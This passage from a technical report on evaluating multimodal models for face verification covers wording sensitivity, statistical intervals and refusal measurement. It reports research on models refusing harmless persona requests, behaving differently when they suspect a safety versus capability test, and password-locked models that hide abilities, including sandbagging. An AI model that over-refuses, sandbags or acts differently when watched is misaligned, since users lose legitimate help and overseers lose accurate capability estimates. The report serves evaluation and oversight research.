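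A significant result also applies only to the wordings tested. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) compared language models while varying only the format of the prompt, such as its spacing and capital letters. When one of two Llama 2 models led by at least 2 points in one format, there was a 14% chance that the other would lead by at least 2 points in a different format. In 76% of those reversals, both leads were significant by McNemar's test, so a researcher who used only one format could have found either model significantly better.

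### How much of the variation comes from wording

To describe a whole set of wordings, the evaluator can split the variation in results into four parts. Some pairs are harder than others, some wordings work better on average, some wordings suit particular pairs, and replies to identical requests differ. Standard statistical software can estimate each part with a mixed-effects model. For *N* pairs, *W* wordings and *R* repeats, the variance of the average score is

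item/*N* + wording/*W* + item-by-wording/(*N* × *W*) + repeat/(*N* × *W* × *R*)

where each name stands for the variance of that part. The wording term shrinks only when the evaluator adds wordings. Suppose the four variances are 0.09, 0.001, 0.03 and 0.039, which add up to 0.16, the variance of a right-or-wrong result at 80% accuracy. The evaluator can spend ten times as many requests in three ways:

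| Plan | Pairs | Wordings | Repeats | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 3.40 points |
| More repeats | 1,000 | 1 | 10 | 3.35 points |
| More pairs | 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 3.19 points |
| More wordings | 1,000 | 10 | 1 | 1.40 points |

In this example, wording accounts for less than 1% of the variance of a single result but most of the uncertainty in the average. Differences between pairs largely cancel out over 1,000 pairs, but the effect of wording can't cancel out when an evaluator uses only one wording. The usual formula ignores wording, so it would give a standard error of only 1.3 points for the starting plan.

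Messing found this effect in data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better reply. He scored the replies with a language model and calculated ordinary 95% intervals from a single combination of wording and scoring model. With 2,000 comparisons, those intervals contained the average over all the combinations only 78% of the time. With more comparisons, they contained it even less often, because they narrowed around the result for one combination.

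The wording term matters only if the evaluator wants to generalise to other wordings. If a product always sends the same request when a user presses a button, that wording is the only relevant one, and she can leave the term out.

Repeating the same requests has a limited effect on precision. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), stable differences between items accounted for 59% to 95% of the variation in scores on a programming benchmark, depending on the model. At 59%, even unlimited repeats would reduce the standard error by only 23%, and at 95% by less than 3%. Repeats may be more useful for measuring refusals, which varied a great deal between identical requests to the OpenAI image model that Datta and colleagues tested. The evaluator should therefore estimate how much variation comes from differences between items and how much from differences between repeats, separately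 for answer rate and accuracy.

### Intervals when people appear in several pairs

McNemar's test and the formula above treat face pairs as independent, but the same person often appears in many of them. If an evaluator makes 1,000 different-person pairs from 50 people, each person appears in 40 pairs on average. If the model confuses one man with half of the people he is paired with, he alone adds 20 false matches, which raises the false match rate by 2 percentage points. Another sample of 50 people might contain nobody like him.

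Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*, simulated two algorithms that both had an actual false match rate of 10%. They used 50 people with five images each, which gives 30,625 comparisons between different people. In their example, an interval that treated the comparisons as independent was so narrow that one algorithm wrongly appeared worse. Two resampling methods from face recognition research led to the same mistake.

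Fogliato and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which works well for error rates near zero, with its variance adjusted because some comparisons involve the same people. When error rates are not close to zero, they also accept the vertex bootstrap, which resamples people instead of pairs. Each round draws people at random from the test set, allowing repeats, and calculates the error rate for the comparisons between them. After perhaps 2,000 rounds, the middle 95% of these rates forms the interval.

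The same method can compare two wordings if the computer calculates the difference between them in each draw. An evaluator with enough people can avoid the problem by putting each person in only one pair.

### How choosing the best wording inflates a score

An evaluator who wants to know the model's underlying ability may try ten wordings and report the highest score. That score is usually too high, because it probably reflects chance as well as better wording.

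Suppose all ten wordings have a true accuracy of 80%, and the evaluator tests each on its own 1,000 independent pairs. The standard error of each score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or about 1.3 points. Messing gives the expected inflation of the top score as the standard error multiplied by the expected maximum of several draws from a standard bell curve, one for each wording. For ten wordings that maximum is 1.54, so the highest-scoring wording looks about 2 points better than it is, on average. With only 100 pairs per wording, the inflation would be about 6 points.

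Using the same pairs for every wording reduces the inflation. If the set happens to contain many easy pairs, all ten scores rise together, and none gains an advantage over the others. Only luck that differs between wordings can decide the winner. If the results for two wordings have a correlation of 0.75 across pairs, the inflation falls by half:

| Equally good wordings tried | Separate pairs for each | Same pairs for all |
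|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7 points | 0.4 points |
| 5 | 1.5 points | 0.7 points |
| 10 | 1.9 points | 1.0 points |
| 50 | 2.8 points | 1.4 points |

Testing every wording on the same pairs does not remove the effect of which pairs were chosen. If the pairs are unusually easy, every score will be too high, including the best wording's.

A held-out set removes the inflation that comes from picking the highest-scoring wording. The evaluator picks the best wording on one group of pairs and reports its score on another group that played no part in the choice. The second score still reflects any real advantage the wording has, without the luck that helped it score highest on the first group. The evaluator should split the set by person, so that nobody appears in both groups. The final score is less precise because it uses fewer pairs, with a standard error of about 1.8 points on 500 pairs instead of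 1.3 on 1,000.

Mizrahi and colleagues recommend a new sample for this purpose, but they didn't use one in their own small test of OpenAI models. They searched about 175 wordings for each task, narrowed them to ten, and took the best score among the ten on the remaining items. Of 40 comparisons between the best wording and the benchmark's original wording, 26 were significant by McNemar's test. Some of the best wording's advantage must be luck, because they chose it and tested it on the same items.

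Developers can exploit this inflation. Messing cites evidence that Meta tested 27 private variants of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena before launch and published only the best score. He estimates that, if a language model using one fixed wording cast the votes, choosing the best of 27 equally good variants would add 56 points to its rating on the site. Averaging over five wordings and three scoring models reduced the estimated gain to 32 points.

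### Research on prompt sensitivity

Research on text tasks gives some idea of how much wording matters when refusals are rare. In an early study, Sclar and colleagues found that formatting alone could change a Llama 2 model's accuracy by up to 76 points on one task. The median gap between the best and worst of ten formats was much smaller, at 7.5 points. They advised researchers to report a range of scores instead of a single one.

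Mizrahi and colleagues tested 20 models on 39 tasks and saw similar swings from paraphrases. Replacing one verb with a near-synonym lowered one model's accuracy by 28 points on average and raised a larger model's, from the same family, by 46. On a rhyming task, the open model Falcon-7B averaged 17% across wordings but scored 74% with the best one. Luck explains little of that 57-point gap, because if all of the roughly 240 wordings were equally good, the best score on 100 items per wording would be only about 11 points above the average.

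Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of this sensitivity to wording comes from scoring. They tested seven models with 12 versions of each request. On a set of multiple-choice science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% under a common automatic method that compares the probabilities a model gives to the answer options instead of using its written reply. When another language model judged the replies, the standard deviation of Gemma 2's accuracy across the 12 versions fell from 28 points to 0.5.

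People who checked a sample of the replies mostly agreed with the model judge. They also found that only 73% of questions had the same verdict under all 12 versions. A stable average can therefore hide many changes in individual answers, which a paired table shows.

Messing's results on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, show how non-answers can make scores look sensitive to wording. Average accuracy under four wordings ranged from 83.9% to 85.3%, and wording accounted for 2.7% of the uncertainty in the score. A fifth wording left out the instruction to reply with a letter, and many replies ran too long and were cut off before giving an answer. Messing excluded this wording, but calculated that counting those replies as wrong would have raised wording's share of the uncertainty to 70%. Counting refusals as wrong could distort a biometric test in the same way.

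*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reports far more sensitivity. Changes to the prompt accounted for about half of the variance in most open-weight models' results and more than a quarter in GPT-5's and Claude Opus 4.5's. These shares are not comparable with Messing's 2.7%, because Romanou and colleagues split the variance of single answers, whereas Messing split the uncertainty in an average, where changes in opposite directions cancel out. Romanou and colleagues also ran each request only once, so their figures include random variation between replies, and they describe the prompt's share as an upper bound.

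Most of their changes were not paraphrases. They also added typos, removed words and inserted stray characters, and for most models the typos and similar changes did much more damage:

| Average drop under the worst version, in points | Paraphrases | Typos and other word-level changes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.38 | 6.49 |
| GPT-5, with minimal reasoning | 5.66 | 9.32 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.49 | 7.54 |
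| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.88 | 7.49 |

Picking the worst of several versions exaggerates these drops a little through chance, just as picking the best would exaggerate a gain. But the paraphrases may have lowered scores less than most rewordings would. GPT-4o wrote them, and Romanou and colleagues suggest that this could have made the questions easier by standardising the language.

Even so, for three of these four models, sensible paraphrases had little effect on average accuracy, as Hua and colleagues also found. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) likewise concludes that the choice among three common prompt styles contributed little variation compared with other sources. So if truthful paraphrases of a face verification request produced a 20-point gap in a recent model, the first things to check would be refusals and scoring. None of this research involved comparing faces, a task that could well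 be more sensitive to wording.

### Personas and false refusals

These studies measured accuracy, but wording can also affect how often a model refuses. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) studied false refusals, in which a model declines a harmless request. The researchers asked 16 open-weight models to judge the logical relation between two sentences, how polite a text was, and how offensive a text was. Most requests asked for the judgement of a persona, an imagined person described by race, gender, religion or disability. They used 15 personas and nine prompts, combining three phrasings with three answer formats.

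The choice of model had the largest effect on refusals, followed by the task, the persona and the prompt. Average refusal rates with personas were 1.4% for the logic task, 5.6% for politeness and 14.7% for offensiveness. On the offensiveness task, adding a persona raised Llama 3 8B's refusal rate by 14 percentage points. Requests with Black and White personas received the most refusals across tasks.

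The study did not involve biometrics, and its ranking of factors depends on what the researchers varied. The models ranged from Llama 2 13B, which refused 87% of the offensiveness requests, to Qwen2.5-32B, which refused none, so the choice of model was bound to have a large effect. An evaluator who tests one model on one task holds constant the two factors that ranked highest.

The prompt's low rank also hides a large effect of answer format. Some prompts let the model reply freely, while others demanded only a label. On the offensiveness task, several models refused far more often when they could reply freely:

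| Refusals on the offensiveness task | Free reply | All three formats |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 54.6% | 23.5% |
| Qwen1.5-32B | 52.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39.7% | 13.2% |

The sampling method gave each format about a third of the requests. For the Qwen and Gemma models, the overall refusal rate is almost exactly a third of the free-reply rate, so nearly all their refusals came from free-reply requests.

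Some of these replies may not have been true refusals. The researchers counted any reply that began with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" as a refusal, and they did not check the replies by hand. A model that can reply freely may apologize and then give the label, which this method would still count as a refusal. An evaluator of face verification should therefore test more than one answer format and read a sample of the supposed refusals in each.

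### When a model takes the request for a test

Some models write out their reasoning before they reply and sometimes mention in it that the user may be testing them. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) examined whether compliance depends on the kind of test the model mentions. They collected 500 replies from Qwen3-32B to each of 55 harmful requests, none of them biometric, which they chose because these requests produced the most remarks about testing.

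The model complied 57% of the time when its reasoning described a test of its capabilities, and 25% of the time when the reasoning described a test of its safety. This 32-point gap is an average over requests, so it doesn't arise simply because some requests prompted both more compliance and more remarks about capability. Zhuang and Aranguri also altered the model's internal activity to make remarks about testing more or less common, and the gap ranged from 24 to 46 points across all the conditions.

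The model did not comply more often than usual when it identified a request as a capability test. Across all replies, it refused 35% of the time when it mentioned no test, 43% when it mentioned a capability test and 80% when it mentioned a safety test. These totals mix different requests, so they are weaker evidence than the 32-point gap.

To test for a causal effect, the researchers inserted short remarks about testing into the model's reasoning. They report that 10 of 11 remarks shifted compliance in the predicted direction, with more compliance after remarks about capability than after remarks about safety. However, one passage in the paper gives the opposite direction, so this result needs confirmation. They saw a similar pattern in a second model, OLMo 3 32B, but did not test any commercial models.

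If face verification requests have a similar effect, a model could answer two truthful wordings at different rates because one looks more like a safety test. Hundreds of neatly arranged face pairs might also look more like a test than an ordinary user's photographs do, so the measured refusal rate could differ from the rate users experience. When the model's reasoning is visible, the evaluator can record how often it remarks on testing under each wording, and what kind of remark it makes. She could then compare answer rates for the same face pair and wording with and without such a remark, although a difference would not prove that the remark caused it.

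## Estimating ability without a request that gets round a refusal

If a model refuses every truthful request to compare two faces, an evaluator can't learn its ability by comparing wordings, but can still estimate it without searching for a request that gets past the refusal. The evaluator can test a version of the model that was never trained to refuse, or a different model that answers. With access to the model's parameters, the evaluator can also retrain it on a few examples, or compare the numbers it computes from each picture without asking it a question.

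| Route | Who can use it | Main cost | What it can miss | Relevance to the released product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version without refusal training | The developer and people it invites | Making and securing an extra version | Skills that later training adds | Strong for ability, none for default behaviour |
| Research access agreed with the developer | Outside evaluators with a contract | Negotiation, possible limits on publishing | Anything behind a safeguard that stays on | Strong if the underlying model is the same |
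| Open-weight model that answers | Anyone with the hardware | Computing time | Closed models | Very weak |
| Fine-tuning on a few examples | Holders of the parameters, or customers if the developer offers it | Labelled pictures of people who consented | Skills that the examples fail to bring out | Indirect, and weaker the longer the training |
| Match scores from internal representations | Holders of the parameters | Little computing | What the model can put into words | Weak for what users can obtain |

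Developers usually add refusals late in training, so they often have an earlier version of the model that would attempt the task. Its output can be hard to score because it hasn't had the late training that also teaches a model to follow instructions. Given two faces and a yes-or-no question, it might write a caption instead of answering. A version with all the later training except the refusal examples is a better comparison, but the developer has to train it separately.

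Outside evaluators need an agreement with the developer on which sources of refusal it will remove. Switching off system-level safeguards, as OpenAI did for some of GPT-6 Astra's benchmarks, leaves trained refusals in place. The agreement also has to cover sharing the pictures, as Google's agreement with Piland and colleagues' university did.

### Open-weight models that answer a plain question

In their October 2025 benchmark, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel asked 27 open-weight models the same yes-or-no question. Besides LFW, AgeDB and CFP, they used CALFW and CPLFW, which are versions of LFW with larger differences in age and pose. They also used RFW, which has equal numbers of pairs from four ethnic groups. For comparison, they ran two specialised systems of the same design, one trained on MS-Celeb, a large collection of celebrity photographs, and the other on artificial faces.

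| Accuracy | Qwen2-VL-7B | Specialised, artificial faces | Specialised, MS-Celeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFW | 93.28% | 98.27% | 99.83% |
| CFP, two frontal views | 93.11% | 98.86% | 99.99% |
| CFP, frontal and profile | 86.93% | 92.24% | 98.27% |
| CPLFW | 75.28% | 85.60% | 92.08% |
| CALFW | 71.95% | 91.48% | 95.45% |
| AgeDB, 30-year gap | 66.03% | 90.40% | 98.28% |
| Average of the six | 81.10% | 92.81% | 97.31% |
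| RFW | 67.75% | 83.40% | 98.40% |

Qwen2-VL-7B had the highest average of the 27. It trailed the stronger specialised system by 32 points on AgeDB and by less than 7 on LFW, where it still made about 40 times as many errors. On RFW, another open-weight model, Valley2, did slightly better than Qwen2-VL-7B, at 69.54%.

These results are a poor guide to closed models because they vary so much even within one family. InternVL3 averaged 72.10% with 8 billion parameters and 72.55% with 38 billion, while Qwen2.5-VL fell from 76.60% with 7 billion to 70.29% with 32 billion. Nine of the 27 models scored within half a percentage point of the 50% expected from guessing. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel tested only one wording and did not report answer rates, so some of those nine might do better with different wording.

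*Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* also used one wording, but it asked nine models for a number from 0 to 100 instead of a yes or no. An equal error rate of 35% means 65% accuracy at that threshold, which allows a rough comparison on RFW:

| Accuracy on RFW | Yes-or-no question | Score from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 67.75% | 65.61% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 67.20% | 65.02% |
| Idefics3-8B | 65.92% | 64.92% |
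| FaceLLM-8B | 66.90% | 70.54% |

The two formats gave results within 4 points for all four models. This is only weak evidence that the format mattered little, because the fairness researchers also averaged scores over several pictures of each person, which should have helped the models. FaceLLM-8B, which its developers fine-tuned on faces, had the lowest equal error rate on both of the study's benchmarks, 5.13% on IJB-C and 29.46% on RFW.

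Depending on the model, between 7,200 and 9,990 of the 10,000 IJB-C comparisons produced usable scores, so up to 28% are missing from the results. The test took about 20 days per model on one high-end processor, so trying five more wordings would have added about 100 days per model.

### Other pictures and other question formats

In *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models for Heterogeneous Face Recognition*, Otroshi Shahreza, George and Marcel tested whether 11 open-weight models could match an ordinary photograph to a picture from a different kind of camera. They asked the models for a score from 0 to 100 and reported the answer rate separately. The answer rate was 100% for most models but between 68% and 76% for Phi-4-Multimodal.

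| Equal error rate | Near-infrared | Short-wave infrared | Thermal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.90% | 12.10% | 28.80% |
| Specialised system | 0.00% | 0.20% | 5.80% |

Qwen3-VL-8B again had an equal error rate of 2.90% on a second near-infrared collection. But at a false match rate of 1%, it recognised 85.70% of same-person pairs in the first collection and only 35.10% in the second. The equal error rate alone would not have shown this difference, which matters to anyone who needs few false matches.

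Coarse scores can make strict thresholds unusable. Gemma-3-4B had an equal error rate of 17.40% on near-infrared pictures but recognised no same-person pairs at a false match rate of 1%. It probably gave its highest score to more than 1% of the different-person pairs, so only a threshold that rejected every pair could meet the limit. In the fairness study, one model gave only two different scores, and the researchers left it out of their analysis.

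Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues also tried adding one example of a matching pair and one of a non-matching pair to their request, a common way to elicit better performance. Qwen3-VL-8B's equal error rate instead rose from 2.90% to 8.80% in near-infrared and from 12.10% to 28.20% in short-wave infrared, and did not change in thermal.

*FaceXBench* (Narayan, VS and Patel, 2025) used far more wordings. Its 5,000 multiple-choice questions come from 757 templates and cover 14 tasks, including face recognition, age estimation and crowd counting. The best of 28 models, Qwen2-VL-72B, scored 57.86%, against about 25% for random choice. But the templates differ in content as well as wording, so the benchmark can't isolate the effect of wording.

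They tested three models with two further instructions. A short description of the task lowered overall scores by 1.1 to 3.7 points, and a request to reason step by step lowered them by 4.4 to 12.0. The choice of wrong answers had a much larger effect. In a small check on age estimation, one model scored 88% when the wrong options were random and 53% when they were close to the right one. Evaluators who use multiple choice to make scoring easier therefore also need to control how hard the options are.

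FaceXBench shows why a closed model's score can't always be compared with an open model's. On questions about age, gender and race, GPT-4o scored 46.93% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 67.40%. Narayan and colleagues found that GPT-4o often declined to answer, and they counted those replies as wrong. If GPT-4o had been as accurate as Gemini whenever it answered, a non-answer rate of 30% would explain the whole gap. They don't report the actual rate.

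### Match scores from inside the model

Match scores computed from embeddings don't depend on refusals or the wording of a request. But they can be far from the answers a model gives, as a comparison of the work of Sony and colleagues with Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel's benchmark shows.

| LFW | Same-person pairs recognised from embeddings, at 1% false matches | Accuracy at that threshold | Accuracy when asked |
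|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 91.73% | 95.4% | 50.00% |
| InternVL3-38B | 47.50% | 73.3% | 90.10% |

The third column is the average of the share of same-person pairs recognised and the 99% of different-person pairs rejected. LLaVA's image encoder separates faces well, but the whole model did no better than guessing when asked. The encoder is an unchanged copy of an earlier model, CLIP, which also scored 91.73% on its own. The claim that LLaVA can verify faces with 95% accuracy is therefore true only for a programmer who extracts the embeddings, not for a user who types the question.

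InternVL3 shows the opposite pattern. A looser threshold could raise the 73.3%, so the comparison with 90.10% is not exact. Still, the model's language part may well use details that a simple similarity measure between embeddings misses, so low match scores from embeddings are weak evidence that a model can't compare faces.

Results from embeddings also depend heavily on the images used. DINO recognised 97.55% of same-eye pairs in the IIT-Delhi iris images, the highest share of any model tested, but only 42.10% in a Notre Dame collection at the same false match rate.

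The results of Sony and colleagues' soft-biometric classifiers need to be compared with a baseline, the score from always choosing the largest group. On ethnicity, the best classifier reached 95.84%, while three that used SAM, a model built to outline objects, each scored 76.00%. The largest ethnic group made up 76.0% of the collection, so these three had probably learned to choose that group every time. Without the baseline, their scores could be mistaken for moderate skill.

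### Hiding an ability to see whether fine-tuning finds it

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on examples of a task. Fine-tuning a refusing model on face pairs with correct answers might be enough to make it answer. But if the model then did badly, the evaluator would not know whether it lacked the skill or the training had failed to bring the skill out.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, studied this problem by hiding abilities they knew a model had. They trained a strong model to answer well when the request contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the good answers without the password, using the model's score with the password to measure how much there was to recover.

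They did this for writing code, solving maths problems, explaining errors in code and answering MMLU's multiple-choice questions. The code model had 7 billion parameters and imitated one with 1 billion. For tasks with long answers, a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 examples were not much better than four. MMLU needed a few hundred examples. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest this is because short answers contain less information and are easier to memorise. Face verification also has short answers, so an evaluator should probably plan for hundreds of pairs.

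The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When the researchers used answers from a mediocre model, the locked model outperformed that model but often stayed well below its hidden ability, however many examples they added. An evaluator who took her "correct" answers from a weak face matcher could therefore underestimate the model she was testing. Even good examples did not fully recover the ability to explain errors in code, probably because the model could not imitate them well.

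Training on examples from one part of a locked task usually unlocked the rest. For example, training on one area of maths restored performance in the others, often even when each area had its own password. Training on an area that the researchers had never locked was not very effective. If refusals behave similarly, training a model to compare photographs of buildings, which it never refuses, may do little to restore its ability to compare faces.

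Sometimes an evaluator can recognise good answers but has no examples of them. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this case with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training favours the correct ones. This recovered most of the hidden ability in code and error explanation. It failed on maths when the model was imitating one so weak that it almost never produced a correct solution, because training then had few correct answers to reward. A model that refuses every face comparison would likewise give training no correct answers to reward.

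The experiments support using fine-tuning as a test, but they only loosely resemble biometric refusals. All the tasks were in text, and the locked models gave poor answers instead of refusing. The researchers also used fine-tuning to lock the models, and such locks may be easier to undo than those from other kinds of training. In a toy experiment with models of 18 million parameters, those that learned the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock. An evaluator could reduce the uncertainty by locking the face comparison skill of an open-weight model and checking whether her own fine-tuning method recovers it.

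Deliberate underperformance on a test, known as sandbagging, could be harder to undo. Greenblatt and colleagues cite earlier work in which some models gave worse answers to users who described themselves as uneducated, so an ability can depend on features of a request that an evaluator would not think to vary. They did not try to model a developer who builds in resistance to fine-tuning to hide an ability from auditors. In that case, failing to recover the ability would be much weaker evidence that the model lacks it.

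### Familiar faces and familiar photographs

Many public face datasets contain celebrities, and general-purpose models train on many captioned pictures from the web. A model might recognise the same actor in two photographs and answer "same person" without comparing the faces. This would show that it can identify famous people, but it could still fail to match two photographs of a stranger. It may also have seen the test photographs, or a published list of the pairs with their answers, during training.

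Narayan and colleagues built FaceXBench from the test portions of existing collections to avoid testing models on data they were trained on. That helps only if developers kept those portions out of training. Narayan and colleagues note that some models may have trained on large face collections such as LAION-Face and FaceCaption-15M.

New pictures can separate these explanations:

| What produces the correct answers | New photographs of the same celebrities | Photographs of private volunteers |
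|---|---|---|
| Memory of the test photographs | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls |
| Knowledge of famous people | Accuracy holds | Accuracy falls |
| Skill at comparing faces | Accuracy holds | Accuracy holds |

The new photographs of celebrities must date from after the end of the model's training data, and the volunteers should have few or no pictures online. The new sets must also be as difficult as the old one, which an evaluator can check with a specialised system that was not trained on any of the people. If that system's accuracy falls by 2 percentage points on the volunteers and the general-purpose model's falls by 12, difficulty explains about 2 points of the model's drop, and the other 10 are probably due to its familiarity with the celebrities.

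The two specialised systems in Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel's benchmark show why the reference system's training matters. Between LFW and RFW, accuracy fell by 15 points for the system trained on artificial faces but by only 1.4 for the one trained on MS-Celeb. RFW's pictures came from MS-Celeb, so the second system may have trained on the people in the test, and the researchers don't mention removing any overlap. If there was overlap, that system's 98.40% on RFW is too high a standard, and Valley2's true gap could be closer to the 14 points that separate it from the system trained on artificial faces.

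Qwen3-VL-8B's low error rate on near-infrared pictures is probably not due to recognising famous people. Researchers recorded the 51 people in that collection over three sessions and, unlike the people in CFP or RFW, they were not chosen as celebrities. This is fairly good evidence that at least one open-weight model can compare unfamiliar faces, although such controlled pictures are easier to compare than most. The model may also have relied on features that change. Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues print one of its explanations, which cites glasses and facial hair and describes a beard as permanent. Adding pairs of pictures of the same man with and without a beard would show how much the model depends on such features.

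### When refusal training changes the skill

Refusal training might weaken an ability as well as hide it. A low score after a model stops refusing could then mean that the model never had the ability, that training weakened it, or that the evaluator's method failed to recover it.

A developer can separate these cases by giving the versions before and after refusal training the same face pairs and comparing their accuracy on the pairs that both answer. A control task, such as comparing buildings, helps show whether any loss is specific to faces. If accuracy falls on faces but not on buildings, the training has probably affected face comparison specifically. If it falls on both, the damage is more general. The developer can also compare embeddings, which requires no answers but tests only the picture-processing part of the model. If developers leave that part unchanged, as LLaVA's did, the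 embeddings will be identical even if the rest of the model has become worse at using them.

A model that has become more reluctant to say "same person" can appear to have lost skill even if it separates people as well as before. It will make fewer false matches but more false non-matches. Asking the earlier and later versions for a score from 0 to 100 and comparing their equal error rates would show whether ability has changed, provided the scores are fine-grained enough.

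Evaluators who fine-tune a model also risk teaching it the skill they are trying to measure. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that when fine-tuning reverses ordinary safety training, it is not always clear whether the model still had the ability or learned it again. They avoided the problem by testing models in which they had hidden the abilities themselves. For a released model, the best available control is a similar model trained on little or no face comparison. If both models reach 90% after fine-tuning on the same 200 examples, the examples may have taught the skill. If the control stays near 50% while the released model reaches 90%, the released model almost certainly had most of the skill already.

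As a check, Greenblatt and colleagues also used the weak model's own poor answers as training examples, which should not have improved performance. Performance still rose slightly on two of the four tasks, so a small gain after fine-tuning does not prove that the examples contained useful information.

Fine-tuning can also make a model worse. Narayan and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 on 70,000 captioned face pictures alone, and it scored 33.58% on FaceXBench. They attribute this poor result to a loss of general reasoning and perception. Mixing in general examples raised the score to about 35.2%, still below the 36.22% that the smaller of the two original LLaVA-1.5 models scored. An evaluator who saw only the fine-tuned score might blame refusal training for damage caused by fine-tuning. Evaluators should therefore run a few unrelated tasks before and after fine-tuning.

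### What guidelines and developers ask for

METR (2024), a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, wrote its example evaluation protocol for the risks of AI systems acting autonomously, but suggests that the accompanying elicitation guidelines could help with any evaluation that depends on a model's capabilities. In the guidelines, METR sets out its priorities for approximating a model's full potential and recommends checks on whether the results are valid.

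METR's *autonomy evals guide* warns that evaluators may overestimate a model's ability if they wrongly treat some failures as spurious, meaning caused by a fault in the test rather than a lack of ability. In a face comparison test, evaluators would overestimate the model if they discarded every refusal as spurious and the refused pairs were harder than the rest.

Developers' frameworks have relied on fine-tuning since at least 2023. Greenblatt and colleagues cite plans by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to use it in tests for dangerous capabilities. They also criticise how Anthropic estimated some of Claude 3's abilities after training it on answers from an earlier Claude, since their own results with mediocre examples suggest that this could have produced an underestimate. OpenAI's 2026 practice of counting refusals as successes in some capability tests can't replace fine-tuning for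 a model that refuses every face comparison.

METR also points to research that could inform a safety margin, an allowance for improvements that people make to a model after the evaluation. In a small example from FaceXBench, Narayan and colleagues gave three models the written output of a specialised program for reading facial expressions, and the models' scores on that task rose by 13 to 30 points. A chat model connected to a specialised face matcher could likewise improve at comparing faces, even if an evaluation had correctly found that it was poor at this unaided.

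## What to report, and for whom

An evaluator who has counted refusals, compared wordings and estimated ability may have a dozen figures for a single model. Different readers need different figures, and one that is useful to some can mislead others.

| Reader | Main question | Figures that answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy regulator | What can an ordinary user find out about a stranger? | Answer rate on plain requests, by task and kind of person; effort needed to get past a refusal |
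| Buyer of an identity-checking product | How many impostors does it let in, and how many customers does it turn away? | False accept and false reject rates in the buyer's own setup, refusals included |
| Developer deciding on release | What could people do with the model if its safeguards failed? | Error rates without refusals, then results with safeguards on |
| Researcher comparing models | Which model is better at the task? | Answer rate and accuracy on answered items under one set of wordings, with item-by-item results |

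A privacy regulator should look first at default behaviour, because most people only use the released product. Accuracy matters less to her than to the other audiences, since a confident wrong name can also do harm. She also needs to know what each answer costs. Tömekçe and colleagues found that models inferred personal facts from photographs 480 times faster and about 117 times more cheaply than human annotators. At that price, someone can send 10,000 photographs and still get 1,000 answers from a model that refuses 90% of requests.

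A buyer should run a large test using the exact request that her product will send. If a system makes no false matches in *n* independent comparisons of different people, the 95% upper limit on its false match rate is about 3/*n*. To show that the system meets NIST's maximum of 1 in 10,000, she would need about 30,000 comparisons with no false matches.

Someone deciding whether to use a model also needs results from repeated runs. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers who tested 14 models point out that two models with the same accuracy can fail differently, one always on the same tasks and the other on different tasks each time. In an identity check, a customer the model always rejects needs another way to prove who she is, but a customer it rejects at random may get through on a second try. The researchers add that 90% accuracy may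 be enough when a person checks the output but too low when the system acts alone.

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs results both with and without its safeguards. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out the reasons, using cyberattacks as its example. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risks are acceptable. It can rest on inability, meaning that the system could not do the harmful thing even without safeguards, or on control, meaning that it cannot do it with the existing safeguards. A low score from a model that refuses supports only the control argument. That argument is weak for an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads it can retrain it, and the developer can't recall the copies.

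A researcher comparing models has to decide how much to standardise. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU, wrote *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) as a guide for outside evaluators. It advises them always to score outputs in the same way, but to let prompts differ between models when the aim is to find each model's best performance. Evaluators who vary the prompts should spend similar effort on each model, or the comparison will partly measure differences in that effort.

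### Why a score does not settle legality

The EU's AI Act regulates biometric systems mainly by their purpose. Since 2 February 2025 it has banned the scraping of faces and the inference of sensitive traits described earlier. It also bans inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons, and bans police from using live remote identification in public spaces, with narrow exceptions.

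The Act treats three further groups of biometric uses as high-risk: remote identification that it doesn't ban, sorting people by sensitive or protected attributes, and emotion recognition. It exempts systems whose only purpose is to confirm that someone is who they claim to be. Age is a borderline case because the high-risk list refers to "sensitive or protected" attributes, but the Act's preamble links these to a list in the General Data Protection Regulation that doesn't include age.

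The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for the biometric uses above and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

A model that infers religion from faces falls under a ban even if it is only 60% accurate, while one that confirms passport holders' identities may not count as high-risk even at 99.9% accuracy. Accuracy matters later, because providers of high-risk systems must state it in the instructions for use. Data protection law applies separately, including to the test photographs.

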